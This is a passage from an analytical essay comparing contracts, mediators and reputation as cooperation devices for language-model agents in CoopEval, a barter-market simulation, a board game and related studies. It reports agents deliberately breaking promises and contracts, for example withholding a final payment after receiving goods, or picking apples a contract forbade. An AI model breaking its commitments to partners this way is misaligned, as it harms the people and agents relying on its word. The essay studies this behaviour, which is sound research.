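The most common justifications were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. This was true of cooperative decisions too, which fits the idea that the devices work by changing incentives. But this is weak evidence, because the prompt told the models to maximise their own points. A model's written reasoning may also differ from what determines its answer, and the judge was one of the six players.

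In their reasoning, models often mentioned trust, or influencing the other players' later behaviour, under repetition and reputation, but hardly ever under the other devices. Under reputation, 58% of the reasoning mentioned uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other device. Without a device, models almost never mentioned trust or the common good. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that delegating was the dominant action but still randomised, to "stay unpredictable".

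### Are contracts and mediators just easier to understand?

Tewolde offers "strategic legibility" as a possible explanation of the ranking. A contract states how the payoffs change. With a mediator, the model's final decision is only whether to delegate to a known rule. With a reputation record, the model has to interpret past moves, predict the partner's next move from them and decide how to respond.

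Reputation+ contains more of the information that the theory calls for than Reputation− does, yet it scores lower. In the prisoner's dilemma, showing two past rounds instead of three raised the average payoff from 1.36 to 1.54 under Reputation+ and from 1.41 to 1.49 under Reputation−. But four rounds did slightly better than three in both versions, so longer histories did not consistently lower the average payoff.

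*The Memory Curse* (2026) also reports that language-model agents can cooperate less in repeated games when their prompts contain more past rounds. In *Coopshift*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2026) looked for the stage of training at which this effect grows. They tested seven families of small open models, with copies of the same model playing each other for 200 rounds. Showing the models 40 past rounds instead of 2 lowered cooperation by about 1 percentage point after basic pretraining alone, about 8 points after training on example answers, and about 11 after further training on preferences or rewards. But in CoopEval's repeated games, the length of the record made little difference, though it ranged only from two to four rounds.

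Other findings are harder to explain by legibility alone. Under the reputation mechanism, models cooperated less with partners that had cooperated in the previous round than with partners that had no record yet. A good record should be easy to read, so these models seem to have understood and exploited it. A higher chance of another round should also make a good reputation more valuable, but scores under reputation tended to be lower when that chance was higher.

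Tewolde and colleagues also used a fifth game, the stag hunt, as a check. Each hunter does best when both hunt a stag together, so the only reason to hunt alone is fear that the other will. The reputation records worked best in this game, with average payoffs of 4.96 and 4.89 out of 5. Contracts worked worst, with 4.33, because GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B did poorly with them. Tewolde and colleagues suggest that contracts may be too complicated for weaker models. Models can use a record when they only need reassurance that their partner will cooperate, but they seem to have difficulty when they are also tempted to exploit a cooperative partner.

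A third possibility is that the models lacked a shared standard. With contracts and mediators, they vote on one proposal and then all respond to the same rule. Under reputation, each model judges the records by itself, with no agreed rule on whether defecting on a defector counts as bad behaviour. Tewolde calls this a possible weakness of the reputation design and suggests that the voting procedure may explain part of the success of contracts and mediators. One could separate these explanations by letting the models vote on a rule for judging records, or by having them play under a contract that nobody has voted on.

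### Limits of the comparison, and later work

CoopEval tests one or two designs from each family, so its ranking applies only to those designs. Tewolde calls the results "a starting point rather than a verdict". A mediator that could see outsiders' moves, or a contract with separate terms for each role, might score quite differently.

Each combination of models played only three times per game and device. Tewolde and colleagues acknowledge that this may be too few for statistically significant results in any single match-up, and they rely on averages over many match-ups.

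The models in CoopEval date from 2024 and 2025, and stronger ones have since replaced them. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test without a device on nine models, most of them newer, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6 and Grok 4.20. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, all but GPT-4o defected essentially every time, so the problem the devices are meant to solve persists in newer models. But the follow-up did not retest contracts or mediators, so it can't show whether their ranking has changed.

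Kundu and colleagues instead tested a device that tells two models how similar their answers are on other tasks. A model may then reason that its partner will probably choose as it does, which favours cooperation. Most versions recovered between 40% and 80% of the gain from cooperation, depending on how they computed the similarity, and they rate the best ones as equal to contracts. This is too generous to the similarity signal, because it compares results from the prisoner's dilemma alone with CoopEval's average over four games. In the prisoner's dilemma, contracts recovered 84% and mediators 83%, so the best similarity signal would rank just below both.

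*Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* (2026) objects that comparisons of this kind largely ignore the cost of the mechanisms they compare. In CoopEval, proposing, voting and signing are free, even though each player makes three decisions under mediation and four under contracting, compared with one in a one-shot game. For a purchase worth a few cents, the cost of the extra decisions could outweigh the gain from cooperating.

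The last limit is that the games are small, fully described in the prompt and, except under repetition and reputation, over after one move. Real agents would have to discover what they could gain from one another, and would often meet again under changed conditions. Ng and Shen (2026), in *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies*, found that mediation did better than contracts in a trading simulation with a similar procedure for proposing and choosing mediators.

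## Why contracts scored higher than mediators in CoopEval

Contracts scored higher than mediators in CoopEval, but Ng and Shen found the opposite ranking, so it is worth examining where the difference came from. The overall scores, 0.801 for contracts and 0.695 for mediators, are averages over four games and six models, and the difference varied from game to game and from model to model.

### The lead by game

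Tewolde and colleagues report the average points in each game. Rescaled to normalised payoffs, they give the following:

| Game | Mediators | Contracts | Contracts' lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0.833 | 0.843 | 0.010 |
| Public goods, three players | 0.474 | 0.876 | 0.402 |
| Traveler's dilemma | 0.667 | 0.710 | 0.043 |
| Trust game | 0.806 | 0.778 | −0.028 |
| Average | 0.695 | 0.801 | 0.106 |

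The public goods game supplies more than nine tenths of the lead. Without it, mediators would average 0.769 and contracts 0.777.

Chance could easily account for the order of contracts and mediators in the prisoner's dilemma, the traveler's dilemma and the trust game, where the gap between them is at most about 1.2 times its standard error. The errors reported for each game match the spread between the three repeats of each match-up. In the public goods game, contracts earned 1.438 points and mediators 1.237. The standard error of that difference is only about 0.006, so running the same models on the same prompts again would almost certainly give the same order in that game.

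Contracts might not score higher than mediators in a different set of games, because their average lead has a standard error of about 0.10 across the four games. CoopEval also has only one three-player game, public goods, so we can't tell from the scores alone whether contracts did better there because of the third player or something else about the game.

In the stag hunt, which the averages leave out, the models scored higher with mediators than with contracts, averaging 4.713 against 4.329 out of a possible 5 points. The gap is about three standard errors and comes from GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B. Both averaged 3.528 with contracts, while with mediators GPT-4o averaged 4.611 and Qwen3-30B averaged 4.806. Qwen3-30B had earned 3.556 with no device, so contracts did not help it. Counting the stag hunt as a fifth game would have shrunk the contracts' lead.

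### The lead by model

The next table gives each model's normalised payoff over all four games, then over the three two-player games only.

| Model | Mediators, four games | Contracts, four games | Mediators, two-player games | Contracts, two-player games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.863 | 0.557 | 0.929 | 0.846 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | 0.868 | 1.055 | 0.938 | 1.003 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | 0.853 | 1.138 | 0.917 | 1.089 |
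| GPT-5.2 | 0.760 | 0.831 | 0.870 | 0.776 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.583 | 0.778 | 0.673 | 0.520 |
| GPT-4o | 0.243 | 0.450 | 0.284 | 0.426 |

Tewolde and colleagues attribute contracts' overall lead to the two weakest models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B, which often failed to delegate to the winning mediator. This explanation fits GPT-4o well, since it earned more with contracts in every game except the traveler's dilemma, but it fits Qwen3-30B less well. Contracts lowered Qwen3-30B's score in the two-player games from 0.673 to 0.520, and its points in the trust game fell from 9.056 to 6.139. Its overall gain comes entirely from the public goods game, where it averaged 1.776 points, more than the 1.5 a player gets when everyone contributes.

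In all four games the total payoff is highest when everyone cooperates, and a contract adds nothing to that total, so one player can earn more than the cooperative payoff only if another earns less. A contract can move points from a player who defects to the players who don't. In the public goods game, suppose the payment difference is d and one player keeps its unit. That player ends up with 2 − d, and each of the two contributors gets 1 + d/2. With d = 1, the smallest whole number that makes contributing dominant, the contributors get 1.5 each, the same as if everyone had contributed. With any larger d, the other player's mistake leaves them better off than full cooperation would.

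CoopEval lets the models choose a very large d. One sample prompt describes a signed contract that pays 18 for one action and charges 3 for the other. If that contract applied to a prisoner's dilemma and paid the 18 for cooperating, a lone defector would end up with −18 and its partner with 21. A difference of 2 between the two transfers would also have made cooperation dominant.

Mediators can also produce scores above 1, though by a smaller margin. Claude averaged 2.083 points in the prisoner's dilemma with mediators, where mutual cooperation gives each player 2. A player can earn 3 by delegating to a mediator that defects when only one player delegates, if the other player cooperates without delegating.

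### Claude's bad repeat

Claude is the only model that did worse with contracts over all four games, again because of the public goods game. It averaged 0.846 points there, less than the 1 point each player gets when everybody defects. The standard error of 0.624 is very large for this game. Three repeats of 1.47, 1.47 and −0.40 would give almost exactly this average and error. The errors of Qwen3-30B and the two Gemini versions are likewise consistent with one unusually good repeat each. Their combined gain of about 1.84 nearly equals the 1.87 that Claude seems to have lost in its bad repeat.

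So Claude probably played the public goods game about as well as the others in two repeats and paid out a lot in the third. If the third repeat had been like the other two, Claude's average over the four games would have been about 0.87 with contracts, the same as with mediators, and Qwen3-30B's would have been about 0.63, not far above its 0.583 with mediators.

It is less clear what went wrong in the third repeat. The lowest payoff in the game without payments is 0.5, so an average of −0.40 requires payments. A player who contributes under a sound contract never ends up with less than 1, because the players who keep their units compensate it. Claude may therefore have either kept its unit under a contract with a heavy fine or contributed under a contract that rewarded keeping. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice" under contracts, which suggests the second explanation.

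CoopEval also reports that the problem typically disappears under replicator dynamics, as GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B become rarer. It may not have disappeared completely in the public goods game. Claude's payoff against the population left after selection averaged 1.153 with a standard error of 0.347, which is consistent with the full 1.5 in two repeats and about 0.46 in the third.

The other players received what Claude paid, so Claude's loss neither explains nor reduces the contracts' lead. The average over all six models measures only how much of the surplus the group captured. A single model's score under contracts also depends on luck in who owed whom, so it is weak evidence of how good the model is at cooperating. Despite its low average, Claude ranks among the three best models in the public goods game with contracts under deviation ratings, another ranking method that Tewolde and colleagues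 use.

### Capable models

Tewolde and colleagues conclude that contracts and mediators are the most effective devices among capable models. The scores support this for the two devices together but give no reason to prefer contracts. After selection, the average payoffs were:

| Game | Mediators | Contracts | Everyone cooperates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.000 | 2.000 | 2 |
| Public goods | 1.500 | 1.498 | 1.5 |
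| Traveler's dilemma | 5.000 | 5.000 | 5 |
| Trust game | 10.000 | 10.000 | 10 |

Even the public goods game, which produced the contracts' lead, ends in a tie after selection. The remaining models reliably delegate or sign and play accordingly, so it no longer matters which device handles mistakes better. The tie slightly overstates how well both devices work, because selection keeps the models that suit the device in use, and these may not be the most capable in general. Still, the contracts' lead seems to depend on a mixed population in which some agents make mistakes.

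### What one lapse costs

In the public goods game, one player's lapse destroys the whole surplus under the strict mediator, but under a signed contract, contributing is still the dominant strategy for the other players.

Suppose each of the three players does its part with probability 0.8, which means delegating to the mediator or, with the contract, contributing once everyone has signed. A player that doesn't do its part keeps its unit.

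| Players who do their part | Probability | Surplus kept by the mediator | Surplus kept by the signed contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 51.2% | All | All |
| Two | 38.4% | None | Two thirds |
| One | 9.6% | None | One third |
| None | 0.8% | None | None |

The mediator preserves 0.8³, or 51%, of the surplus on average, while the contract preserves 80%, because each contributed unit adds 0.5 to the group's total whatever the others do.

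However, the contract takes effect only if all three players sign. If each also signs with probability 0.8, all three sign 51% of the time, and the contract saves 0.51 × 0.8, or 41%. This is less than the mediator saves, because players can still make mistakes after signing the contract.

In general, suppose each of n players delegates with probability p, signs with probability s, and cooperates with probability c once the contract is in force. The mediator preserves a fraction pⁿ of the surplus and the contract preserves sⁿc, so the contract does better if c > (p/s)ⁿ.

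If players sign no more reliably than they delegate, the right-hand side is at least 1, so the contract can't outperform the mediator. If they sign more reliably, the condition gets easier to meet as the number of players grows. With p and c both at 0.8, the signing rate has to exceed 89% for two players and 86% for three. With p and c still at 0.8 and a signing rate of 95%, the contract saves 72% of the surplus for two players, compared with 64% for the mediator. The figures are 69% and 51% for three players, and 48% and 11% for ten.

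Both formulas use average rates, although the six models differ greatly. Averaging causes no error in the mediator formula as long as a model's rate doesn't depend on its partners. Every combination of models plays, so the product of the players' rates, averaged over all combinations, equals the average rate raised to the nth power.

The contract formula also assumes that each cooperator adds a fixed share of the surplus. This holds in the prisoner's dilemma and the public goods game, but not in the trust game, where the total depends only on the investor, or in the traveler's dilemma, where the two sellers together earn twice the lower price. If one seller in the traveler's dilemma asks 5 under a signed contract and the other asks 2, there is no surplus. If the other asks 4, two thirds of the surplus remains. Contracts should therefore have less of an advantage in the traveler's dilemma.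 Their measured lead there is small, but 0.043 is too close to zero to confirm the prediction.

The prisoner's dilemma allows a better check. Mediators saved 83.3% of the surplus there, which implies a delegation rate of about 91%, and contracts saved 84.3%. If the models had been equally reliable in the public goods game, mediators would have saved 0.91³, or about 76%, and contracts at most 84%, since requiring a third signature can only lower the figure. Contracts would then have led by at most 0.08, but the measured lead was 0.40.

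So the extra player explains perhaps a fifth of the lead in the public goods game. The rest must come from the models handling mediators worse in that game than in the prisoner's dilemma. A score of 0.474 corresponds to a delegation rate of only 78%, if we blame delegation alone. The contracts' score of 0.876, on the other hand, implies that the models signed at least 96% of the time, or close to it. (GPT-4o sometimes contributes with no device in place, which blurs both estimates slightly.)

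### Proposals

Delegation may have looked so unreliable because the winning mediator was often bad, and a model is right not to delegate to a bad mediator. Tewolde and colleagues checked how often each proposal would make the cooperative outcome stable if the players adopted it.

In the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game, it was a Nash equilibrium for everyone to delegate under 80% to 89% of the proposed mediators. In the traveler's dilemma and the public goods game, the rate was about 22% lower, or between 60% and 70%. GPT-4o's proposals tended to fail in both games, Qwen3-30B's in the traveler's dilemma, and GPT-5.2's in the public goods game.

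Sound mediators make up the same share of possible designs in the public goods game as in the prisoner's dilemma. In the public goods game, a design sets one of two actions, contribute or keep, for each possible number of delegators from one to three, which gives eight designs. Delegation by all three players is an equilibrium under the two that contribute for three delegators and keep for two. In the prisoner's dilemma, delegation by both players is an equilibrium under one design out of four.

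The public goods game may be harder because the right rule is less obvious. In the prisoner's dilemma, a mediator designed only to benefit its client defects for a lone delegator, because defecting always gives the client more. In the public goods game, two delegators get 1 each whether the mediator contributes their units or keeps them, so a designer who considers only the delegators has no reason to choose one over the other. The choice changes only what the third player gets by staying out. This explanation comes from the payoffs and nobody has tested it, but it would account for a strong model like GPT-5.2 getting the design wrong.

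Contracts have the opposite pattern. The proposals made cooperation weakly dominant in 94% of cases in the public goods game and in 81% in the prisoner's dilemma, while the trust game was difficult. The size of the payment that each game requires explains most of this:

- **Public goods.** Since the models may propose only whole numbers, any contract that pays at least 1 more for contributing than for keeping is enough.
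- **Prisoner's dilemma.** Qwen3-30B's proposals made cooperation a Nash equilibrium but not dominant. This can happen only if the payment difference is exactly 1, so Qwen3-30B must have proposed payments one point short of what was needed.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** A small fine on asking 4 supports an equilibrium at 5 without making it dominant, and Claude's contracts usually achieved only that.
- **Trust game.** The difference has to be at least 10 to hold the trustee. Only 50% to 67% of most models' proposals achieved this, and Claude managed 83%.

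The trust game is also where mediators did better than contracts. Mediators don't need numbers, so they can deal with a trustee's temptation of 10 as easily as a temptation of 1.

### Votes and signatures

Players need only one sound proposal, so bad ones may do little damage. If 65% of proposals are sound and errors are independent, at least one of three will be sound about 96% of the time. If 85% are sound, at least one of two will be sound about 98% of the time. A few bad designers therefore can't explain the low score in the public goods game unless the voters also failed to recognise the sound design.

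In most games, players unanimously approved at least one proposal between 70% and 90% of the time. Tewolde and colleagues name mediators in the public goods game and contracts in the trust game as exceptions, presumably because approval rates were lower. In both cases, the device also scored lower than the other device in the same game. Two cases aren't many, but they suggest that the players' ability to agree on a sound proposal matters as much as how the device works afterwards.

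Players unanimously signed the winning contract more often than they unanimously approved a proposal. Choosing an action afterwards was the easiest decision for the models to reason about. Mediators left more room for error at the end, since GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B didn't consistently delegate even to the winning mediator.

Part of the gap between contracts and mediators may be due to how CoopEval asks the questions. A model signs a contract by answering yes or no, but to delegate to a mediator it has to assign percentages to all the available actions, including delegation. GPT-4o tends to randomise, and with contracts it can do so only after signing, when a lapse harms the group much less.

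Suppose two reliable models play the public goods game with a third that puts 70% on the right action whenever it has to give percentages. With a strict mediator, the group gets 70% of the surplus on average. With a contract that all three have signed, it gets 90%, because the two reliable models always contribute their units. If the third model also had to give percentages for signing, the contract figure would fall to 63%, below the mediator's 70%.

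### Simplicity or procedure

Mediators did clearly better than contracts in the stag hunt and may have done better in the trust game. These results don't fit well with Tewolde's proposal that contracts scored higher overall because they are easier to understand. If that were the whole explanation, contracts should have led in every game.

A more precise explanation is that a signed contract makes cooperation dominant in all four games, while a counting mediator can't make delegation dominant in the traveler's dilemma or the trust game. If so, the contracts' lead should be largest in those two games, but it was 0.043 in one and negative in the other. Poor contracts in the trust game may be hiding some of the effect, since a contract with too small a payment doesn't make sharing dominant either. But the large lead appeared in a game where a good mediator also makes delegation weakly dominant.

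The proposal and voting procedure is harder to rule out as an explanation. Contracts and mediators both went through it, but it favours whichever is easier to design for a given game. That was the contract in the public goods game and the mediator in the trust game.

An experiment could separate these explanations by giving the models fixed designs instead of having them write their own. The models would play public goods games with two, three and more players, using either the strict mediator or a contract that pays 1 for contributing, and would answer yes or no when asked to delegate or sign. If contracts still pulled ahead as the groups grew, the cause would be that a mediator's rule spreads one player's lapse to everyone. If the two devices did equally well, the contracts' lead in CoopEval would be due mostly to bad mediator designs and the answer format, and a platform could remove it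 by supplying a good mediator.

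## Tests in simulated markets and bargaining games

In CoopEval, the agents agreed on one contract or one mediator for one short game, and contracts worked better than mediation. Ng and Shen tested both in a market that ran for 200 rounds and found the opposite. Mediation produced the most utility of their eight conditions, while agents with contracts did slightly worse than agents that could only talk.

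### A barter market with defectors

The market has three goods and 18 agents, all running on the language model DeepSeek-V3. Six agents produce each good. An agent loses 1 for each unit it makes and gains 3 for each unit it consumes of the other two goods. It gains nothing from consuming its own good. There is no money, so the agents swap goods directly. An agent that makes two units, swaps them for one unit of each of the other two goods and consumes both earns 3 + 3 − 2 = 4 that round. An agent that never trades gains nothing and loses 1 for every unit it makes.

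An agent that receives an offer can accept it, reject it, or take the goods and hand over nothing. Taking without delivering is tempting because the agent may later swap the unit it kept for one worth 3. The prompt told each agent that it had no obligation to cooperate and should maximise only its own utility. But unlike in the one-shot games, the agents dealt with the same seven to nine neighbours round after round, saw each partner's record and could warn one another in public, all of which helps to sustain cooperation.

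For the first 50 rounds, the market held only these 18 agents. Ng and Shen then added programmed defectors, which never deliver. Four entered in round 51, four more in round 101 and eight more in round 151. The table gives the original agents' average utility in each period.

| Condition | Rounds 1–50, no defectors | Rounds 51–100, 4 defectors | Rounds 101–150, 8 defectors | Rounds 151–200, 16 defectors | Total |
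|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 388 | 402 | 407 | 1,556 |
| Communication only | 318 | 310 | 298 | 283 | 1,209 |
| Contracts | 271 | 287 | 285 | 287 | 1,130 |

Among the other conditions, letting agents cut their trade links to defectors came second with 1,352, and letting them pay to punish defectors came last with 685.

The agents designed the mediator themselves, as in CoopEval. Before trading began, each proposed a rule for what the mediator would do with a trade if both parties delegated it and if only one did. The mediator could carry out the trade as proposed, split the difference, or cancel. The agents voted once, and the winning rule applied for the whole session. Each agent then decided trade by trade whether to delegate. When both parties delegated to a mediator that carried out trades, the goods changed hands at the same moment, so neither party could cheat.

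The agents used the mediator for 57.8% of trades. Ng and Shen report no defections in the other trades, and suggest that the option of mediation was enough to deter defection. The trading records could have had the same effect. When Ng and Shen replaced the programmed defectors with language models instructed to do damage, mediation lost at most 13.3% of its utility.

### Why contracts trailed

A contract in this market covers a single trade. One agent proposes the terms, the other signs or rejects them, and an agent that fails to deliver pays the other a penalty of 6, twice the value of a unit. The agents proposed 4,817 contracts over the 200 rounds, rejected 723 and let 725 expire. Of the 3,330 signed contracts that came due, 708 (21.3%) ended in breach. About 54% of the proposals led to the agreed exchange. Ng and Shen counted 2,717 trades with contracts, compared with 8,330 with mediation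 and 12,563 with communication only.

Ng and Shen think that the penalty discouraged agents from signing, that each breach made them warier of the next contract, and that a process with several steps gave them more chances to refuse. Agents that would have delivered anyway gained nothing from the extra steps.

Agents lose no utility by sending messages in this market, so a long negotiation hurts them only if a deal fails or comes too late. That can easily happen because goods spoil. At the start of each round, an agent loses 20% of its stock and the simulation rounds down what is left, so an agent with one unsold unit loses it. A mediator avoids most of these losses because the agents agree on its rule once and can then use it for thousands of trades.

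The timing of the losses supports this explanation. In the first 50 rounds, before any defectors had entered the market, utility was already lower with contracts (271) than with communication only (318). As defectors arrived, utility fell steadily with communication only but stayed level with contracts, and by the last period the two were about equal. So contracts seem to have protected the agents, but this protection made up for the initial disadvantage only once nearly half the market consisted of defectors.

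Trade counts make contracts look worse than they were. Agents with contracts made 78% fewer trades than agents that could only talk, but earned only 6.5% less. The 18 agents' total utility per trade was about 7.5 with contracts and 1.7 with communication only. Swapping one unit for one unit gains a pair only 4, so either the contracts covered larger deals or the count leaves out trades that agents made without a contract. Agents with a mediator also made a third fewer trades than agents that could only talk, but earned 29% more, so the number of trades is a poor guide to how well a market works.

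The contract's penalty stayed at 6 however large the deal was, a weakness that better terms could have fixed. If an agent can swap each unit it withholds for another unit worth 3, it gains 3 and loses 6 by breaking a contract for one unit. For two units the gain equals the penalty, and for more than two the agent comes out ahead by breaking the contract. CoopEval's contracts could also fail to deter defection, but only because a model had chosen too small a payment.

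Ng and Shen's contracts only penalise breach, whereas the models in CoopEval could also write contracts that reward cooperation. Between two parties the payoffs are the same either way, but an agent may be slower to sign a contract that mentions only a penalty, especially if its own goods might spoil before delivery.

The paper also doesn't make clear what the simulation enforced. It says the engine enforces delivery once both parties have signed, yet it reports 708 breaches. Perhaps the engine could transfer only goods that an agent had, in which case some breaches were accidents. The count also doesn't separate the original agents from the programmed defectors, so we can't tell how often the language models deliberately broke contracts.

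The prompts gave mediation an advantage. The prompt that asked for a mediator design included a sample answer that works well for a two-party trade, a rule that carries out the trade if both agents delegate and cancels it if only one does. Another prompt described delegation as the agent's "strongest tool against defection". CoopEval's models had to find a good mediator themselves, and often failed to in the public goods game.

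Ng and Shen ran each condition once, with a single model, and list both as limitations. The gap of 79 between the contract and communication-only conditions could easily be due to chance. The gap of 426 between the mediation and contract conditions is harder to attribute to chance, but its uncertainty can't be estimated without repeated runs.

### Three kinds of contract on a game board

The contracts in Ng and Shen's market all had the same form. *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* compares three forms in a board game called CT-Bench. The comparison includes no mediator, so it can't show whether contracts or mediators work better, but it does show how much the results depend on what a contract covers.

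Two players, Red and Blue, cross a board of four by four squares from the top-left corner to the bottom-right. Stepping on a square uses up a chip of that square's colour. Seven squares are red, seven are blue, and the start and goal squares are green. Red starts with 14 red chips and Blue with 14 blue ones, and each also has two green chips. A player that reaches the goal gets 20 points plus 5 for each chip left over, and a player that doesn't gets nothing. The shortest route takes six steps, which can leave each player with 10 chips, so the best possible score is 20 + 5 × 10 = 70 each, or 140 together.

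On 20 of the boards, both players can finish with their own chips. On another 20, each player needs two of the other's chips. On the remaining 40, only Red can finish alone. In the main version of the game, the players can't swap chips directly. They can only make non-binding promises to spend chips on some of each other's later moves. Keeping a promise uses up a chip worth 5 points, so a player that has already received the help it needs gains by breaking its word. Without a contract, the six models tested broke 32% of these promises on average. Haiku 4.5 broke 1% and Qwen-3-30B broke 94%.

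Before the first move, the players can negotiate one of these contracts:

- **Contracts on moves.** The players list particular squares and who will pay for the other's step onto each. The game then transfers the chips automatically, and a player that can't pay scores zero.
- **Contracts on the outcome.** Each player promises the other between 0 and 20 points, to be paid if the promising player reaches the goal.
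- **Natural-language contracts.** The players agree on squares, as in a contract on moves, but nobody turns the agreement into a list. Another language model rereads the whole negotiation at each turn and decides whether it covers the move.

The table gives the joint reward as a share of the maximum of 140. In the normalised payoffs of earlier tables, zero meant that everyone defected. It does not mean that here, because two players who ignore each other still score well on a board where neither needs help.

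| Contract | Joint reward, promised help | Both players finish | Joint reward, direct swaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.77 | 60% | 0.81 |
| On moves | 0.89 | 79% | 0.84 |
| On the outcome | 0.78 | 62% | 0.82 |
| Natural language | 0.75 | 57% | 0.73 |

Contracts on moves recovered about half of the reward the players were missing. They helped much less when the players could swap chips directly, since a swap leaves no promise to break. Contracts on moves resemble the mediator in Ng and Shen's market, because they carry out the agreed transfer themselves. Outcome contracts, which only change the final payoffs, did barely better than no contract.

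Contracts mostly helped models that did badly without them. Contracts on moves raised Qwen-3-30B's joint reward from 0.52 to 0.82 and GPT-4.1's from 0.72 to 0.88, but LLaMA Maverick's barely changed, going from 0.97 to 0.96. On boards where each player needs the other, GPT-4.1 as Red and Qwen-3-30B as Blue scored 0 and 8 without a contract and 54 and 47 with one. When GPT-4.1 played with Haiku 4.5, which kept all its promises, a contract lowered the combined score from 130 to 120. Contracts in the barter market also made results somewhat worse among reliable partners and better among unreliable ones.

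Natural-language contracts did the most harm where the players needed each other most. On those boards, both players finished in 46% of games, compared with 61% with no contract and 79% with contracts on moves. The judge made only 3 mistakes in 1,155 approved moves, so its errors don't explain the difference. The two players needed four chips from each other in total, but both kinds of contract covered only about 2.6 squares per game, so they still had to make further deals. They made an average of 0.7 such deals per game with a natural-language contract and 1.4 with a contract on moves. When the models turned down a deal, they cited the contract 94% of the time with natural-language contracts and 74% of the time with contracts on moves. They seem to have treated vague, incomplete natural-language contracts as if they settled everything.

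The outcome contracts may have failed because the payments were too small. On a board where each player needs two chips, helping costs 10 points. In one sample negotiation, GPT-4.1 proposed that each player pay the other 10 points on finishing, which exactly covers that cost, so neither gains by helping. Qwen-3-30B's contracts for CoopEval's prisoner's dilemma had the same flaw.

On the boards where only Blue needs help, 39% of the outcome contracts promised points to just one player. Some one-sidedness makes sense because Red loses 5 points with every chip it hands over and can finish without Blue, so Blue has to offer points to make helping worthwhile. How many it offers depends on bargaining power. In a separate test with GPT-4.1, Red secured a net 12.9 points when the players could see each other's positions and chips, but only 5.1 when they couldn't. Contracts on moves were more even.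 They raised the average reward of Blue, the weaker player, by 68% but left Red's about the same, so Red had little reason to sign them.

These results come from six models that are now fairly old, usually playing against copies of themselves. Every model except GPT-4.1 had one run per board. Repeating GPT-4.1's games five times did not change the ranking of its contracts.

### Earlier contract experiments

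Researchers first tried contracts on language-model agents in 2023. Yocum, Christoffersen and colleagues built social dilemmas in the computer game Minecraft and reported preliminary evidence that contracts improve outcomes (*Mitigating Generative Agent Social Dilemmas*, 2023). In a sample negotiation, two agents agree that one will get 37 emeralds and the other 41, because the second will do more of the mining.

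A year later, Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Get It Cooperating*, had GPT-4 agents negotiate the size of a penalty in contracts whose other terms were fixed. Each round, a randomly chosen agent could propose a penalty and the others voted on it. In a public goods game, contracts raised the total reward by 40%. In a version of the apple-picking game from the reinforcement-learning experiments, the gain was 33%, and the apples lasted 18 rounds instead of 13.

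The reported gain of 200% in the prisoner's dilemma looks too high. In Yan and colleagues' example game, two sellers earn 10 each if both defect and 20 each if both cooperate, so a contract could at most double the total, a gain of 100%. The samples were also small, with ten runs of each simple game and five of the apple game.

When Yan and colleagues also let the agents choose whom to contract with and for how many rounds, performance got worse. In several cases, GPT-4 agents agreed to contracts that restricted picking nearby apples, then picked those apples and paid the penalty. In one public goods run, an agent first rejected the contract and kept its money, and the others soon copied it and gave up on contracts. These models are far weaker than current ones, but each result suggests that asking agents to write more of the contract gives them more ways to fail.

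### Paying agents, binding them, and trusting them

Two other studies from 2026 test related devices. *Financial Fragility in Societies of LLM Agents* compares paid commitments with free ones. In one of its simulations, 15 depositors decide over 12 rounds whether to withdraw their money from a bank. Each withdrawal can force the bank to sell assets at a discount, and the bank fails if too many depositors leave. Without a device, it failed in 77% of runs.

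The researchers let the bank pay depositors who promised to stay, let it ask for the promise without paying, or let the depositors form a coalition. In each case, the simulation blocked committed depositors from withdrawing. On a scale from 0 (the worst possible outcome) to 1 (the best), the average score was 0.22 without any of these arrangements, 0.51 with payments, 0.62 with unpaid agreements and 0.74 with coalitions. Paid commitments also did not score highest in the study's other two settings, debt renewal and crowdfunding.

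The payments were costly because the bank had to make them. Every promised payment added to its debts and pushed it closer to failure, so it made few offers. A payment between two traders doesn't weaken the market this way. The study's ranking is also uncertain, since the averages for the bank have standard errors of about 0.15 across the seven models. But the study shows that binding the agents' moves can work without payment, and that payments can use up the resource the agents are trying to protect.

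*Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (Sajja, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) tested much newer models: Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol. The models played a customer and a caterer negotiating an unenforced 11-week deal. When costs were predictable, they negotiated fairly efficient contracts. In one setting where ingredient prices varied a lot and much of the food spoiled or went missing, only 3 of the 9 pairings of models agreed on deals that were good for both sides on average. This may be another reason why a separate contract for each trade works badly in a market with perishable goods, since even strong models have trouble writing terms for an uncertain future.

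Sajja and colleagues then had the models carry out prepared contracts with a partner that kept its side as long as they did. The models broke the contract in 16% to 90% of games, depending on the model and its role. GPT-5.6 Sol did so most often as a customer, usually by withholding the last payment after receiving all the food. Telling the models not to break contracts, or that they would meet the partner again, cut the rate to between 2.8% and 13.1%. As in CoopEval, the prompt had told the models to maximise their own utility, and breaking the contract usually raised it.

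Escrow would remove the temptation to withhold the last payment, because the customer hands over the money before delivery. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in commerce between AI agents, describes payment protocols that hold money in escrow, including one where a third-party agent checks the goods before releasing the money. Such a system combines a trusted third party with a payment that depends on what the seller does.

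### What could explain the opposite rankings

Tewolde and colleagues found that contracts worked better than mediators, and Ng and Shen found the opposite, but the two studies differ in much more than their settings.

The most obvious difference is how often the agents had to negotiate. In CoopEval, a single contract or mediator covered the whole game. In the market, the agents designed one mediator for 200 rounds but negotiated a new contract for every trade. Ng and Shen therefore compared one standing rule, which happened to be a mediator, with thousands of separate deals. Each agent could instead have signed one standing contract requiring anyone who takes goods without delivering to pay three times the number of units withheld plus 1.

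The number of parties probably matters as well. Most of the contracts' lead in CoopEval came from the three-player public goods game, where one player's failure to delegate can wipe out the whole group's gains. Every trade in the market has two parties, so a failure to delegate affects only that trade.

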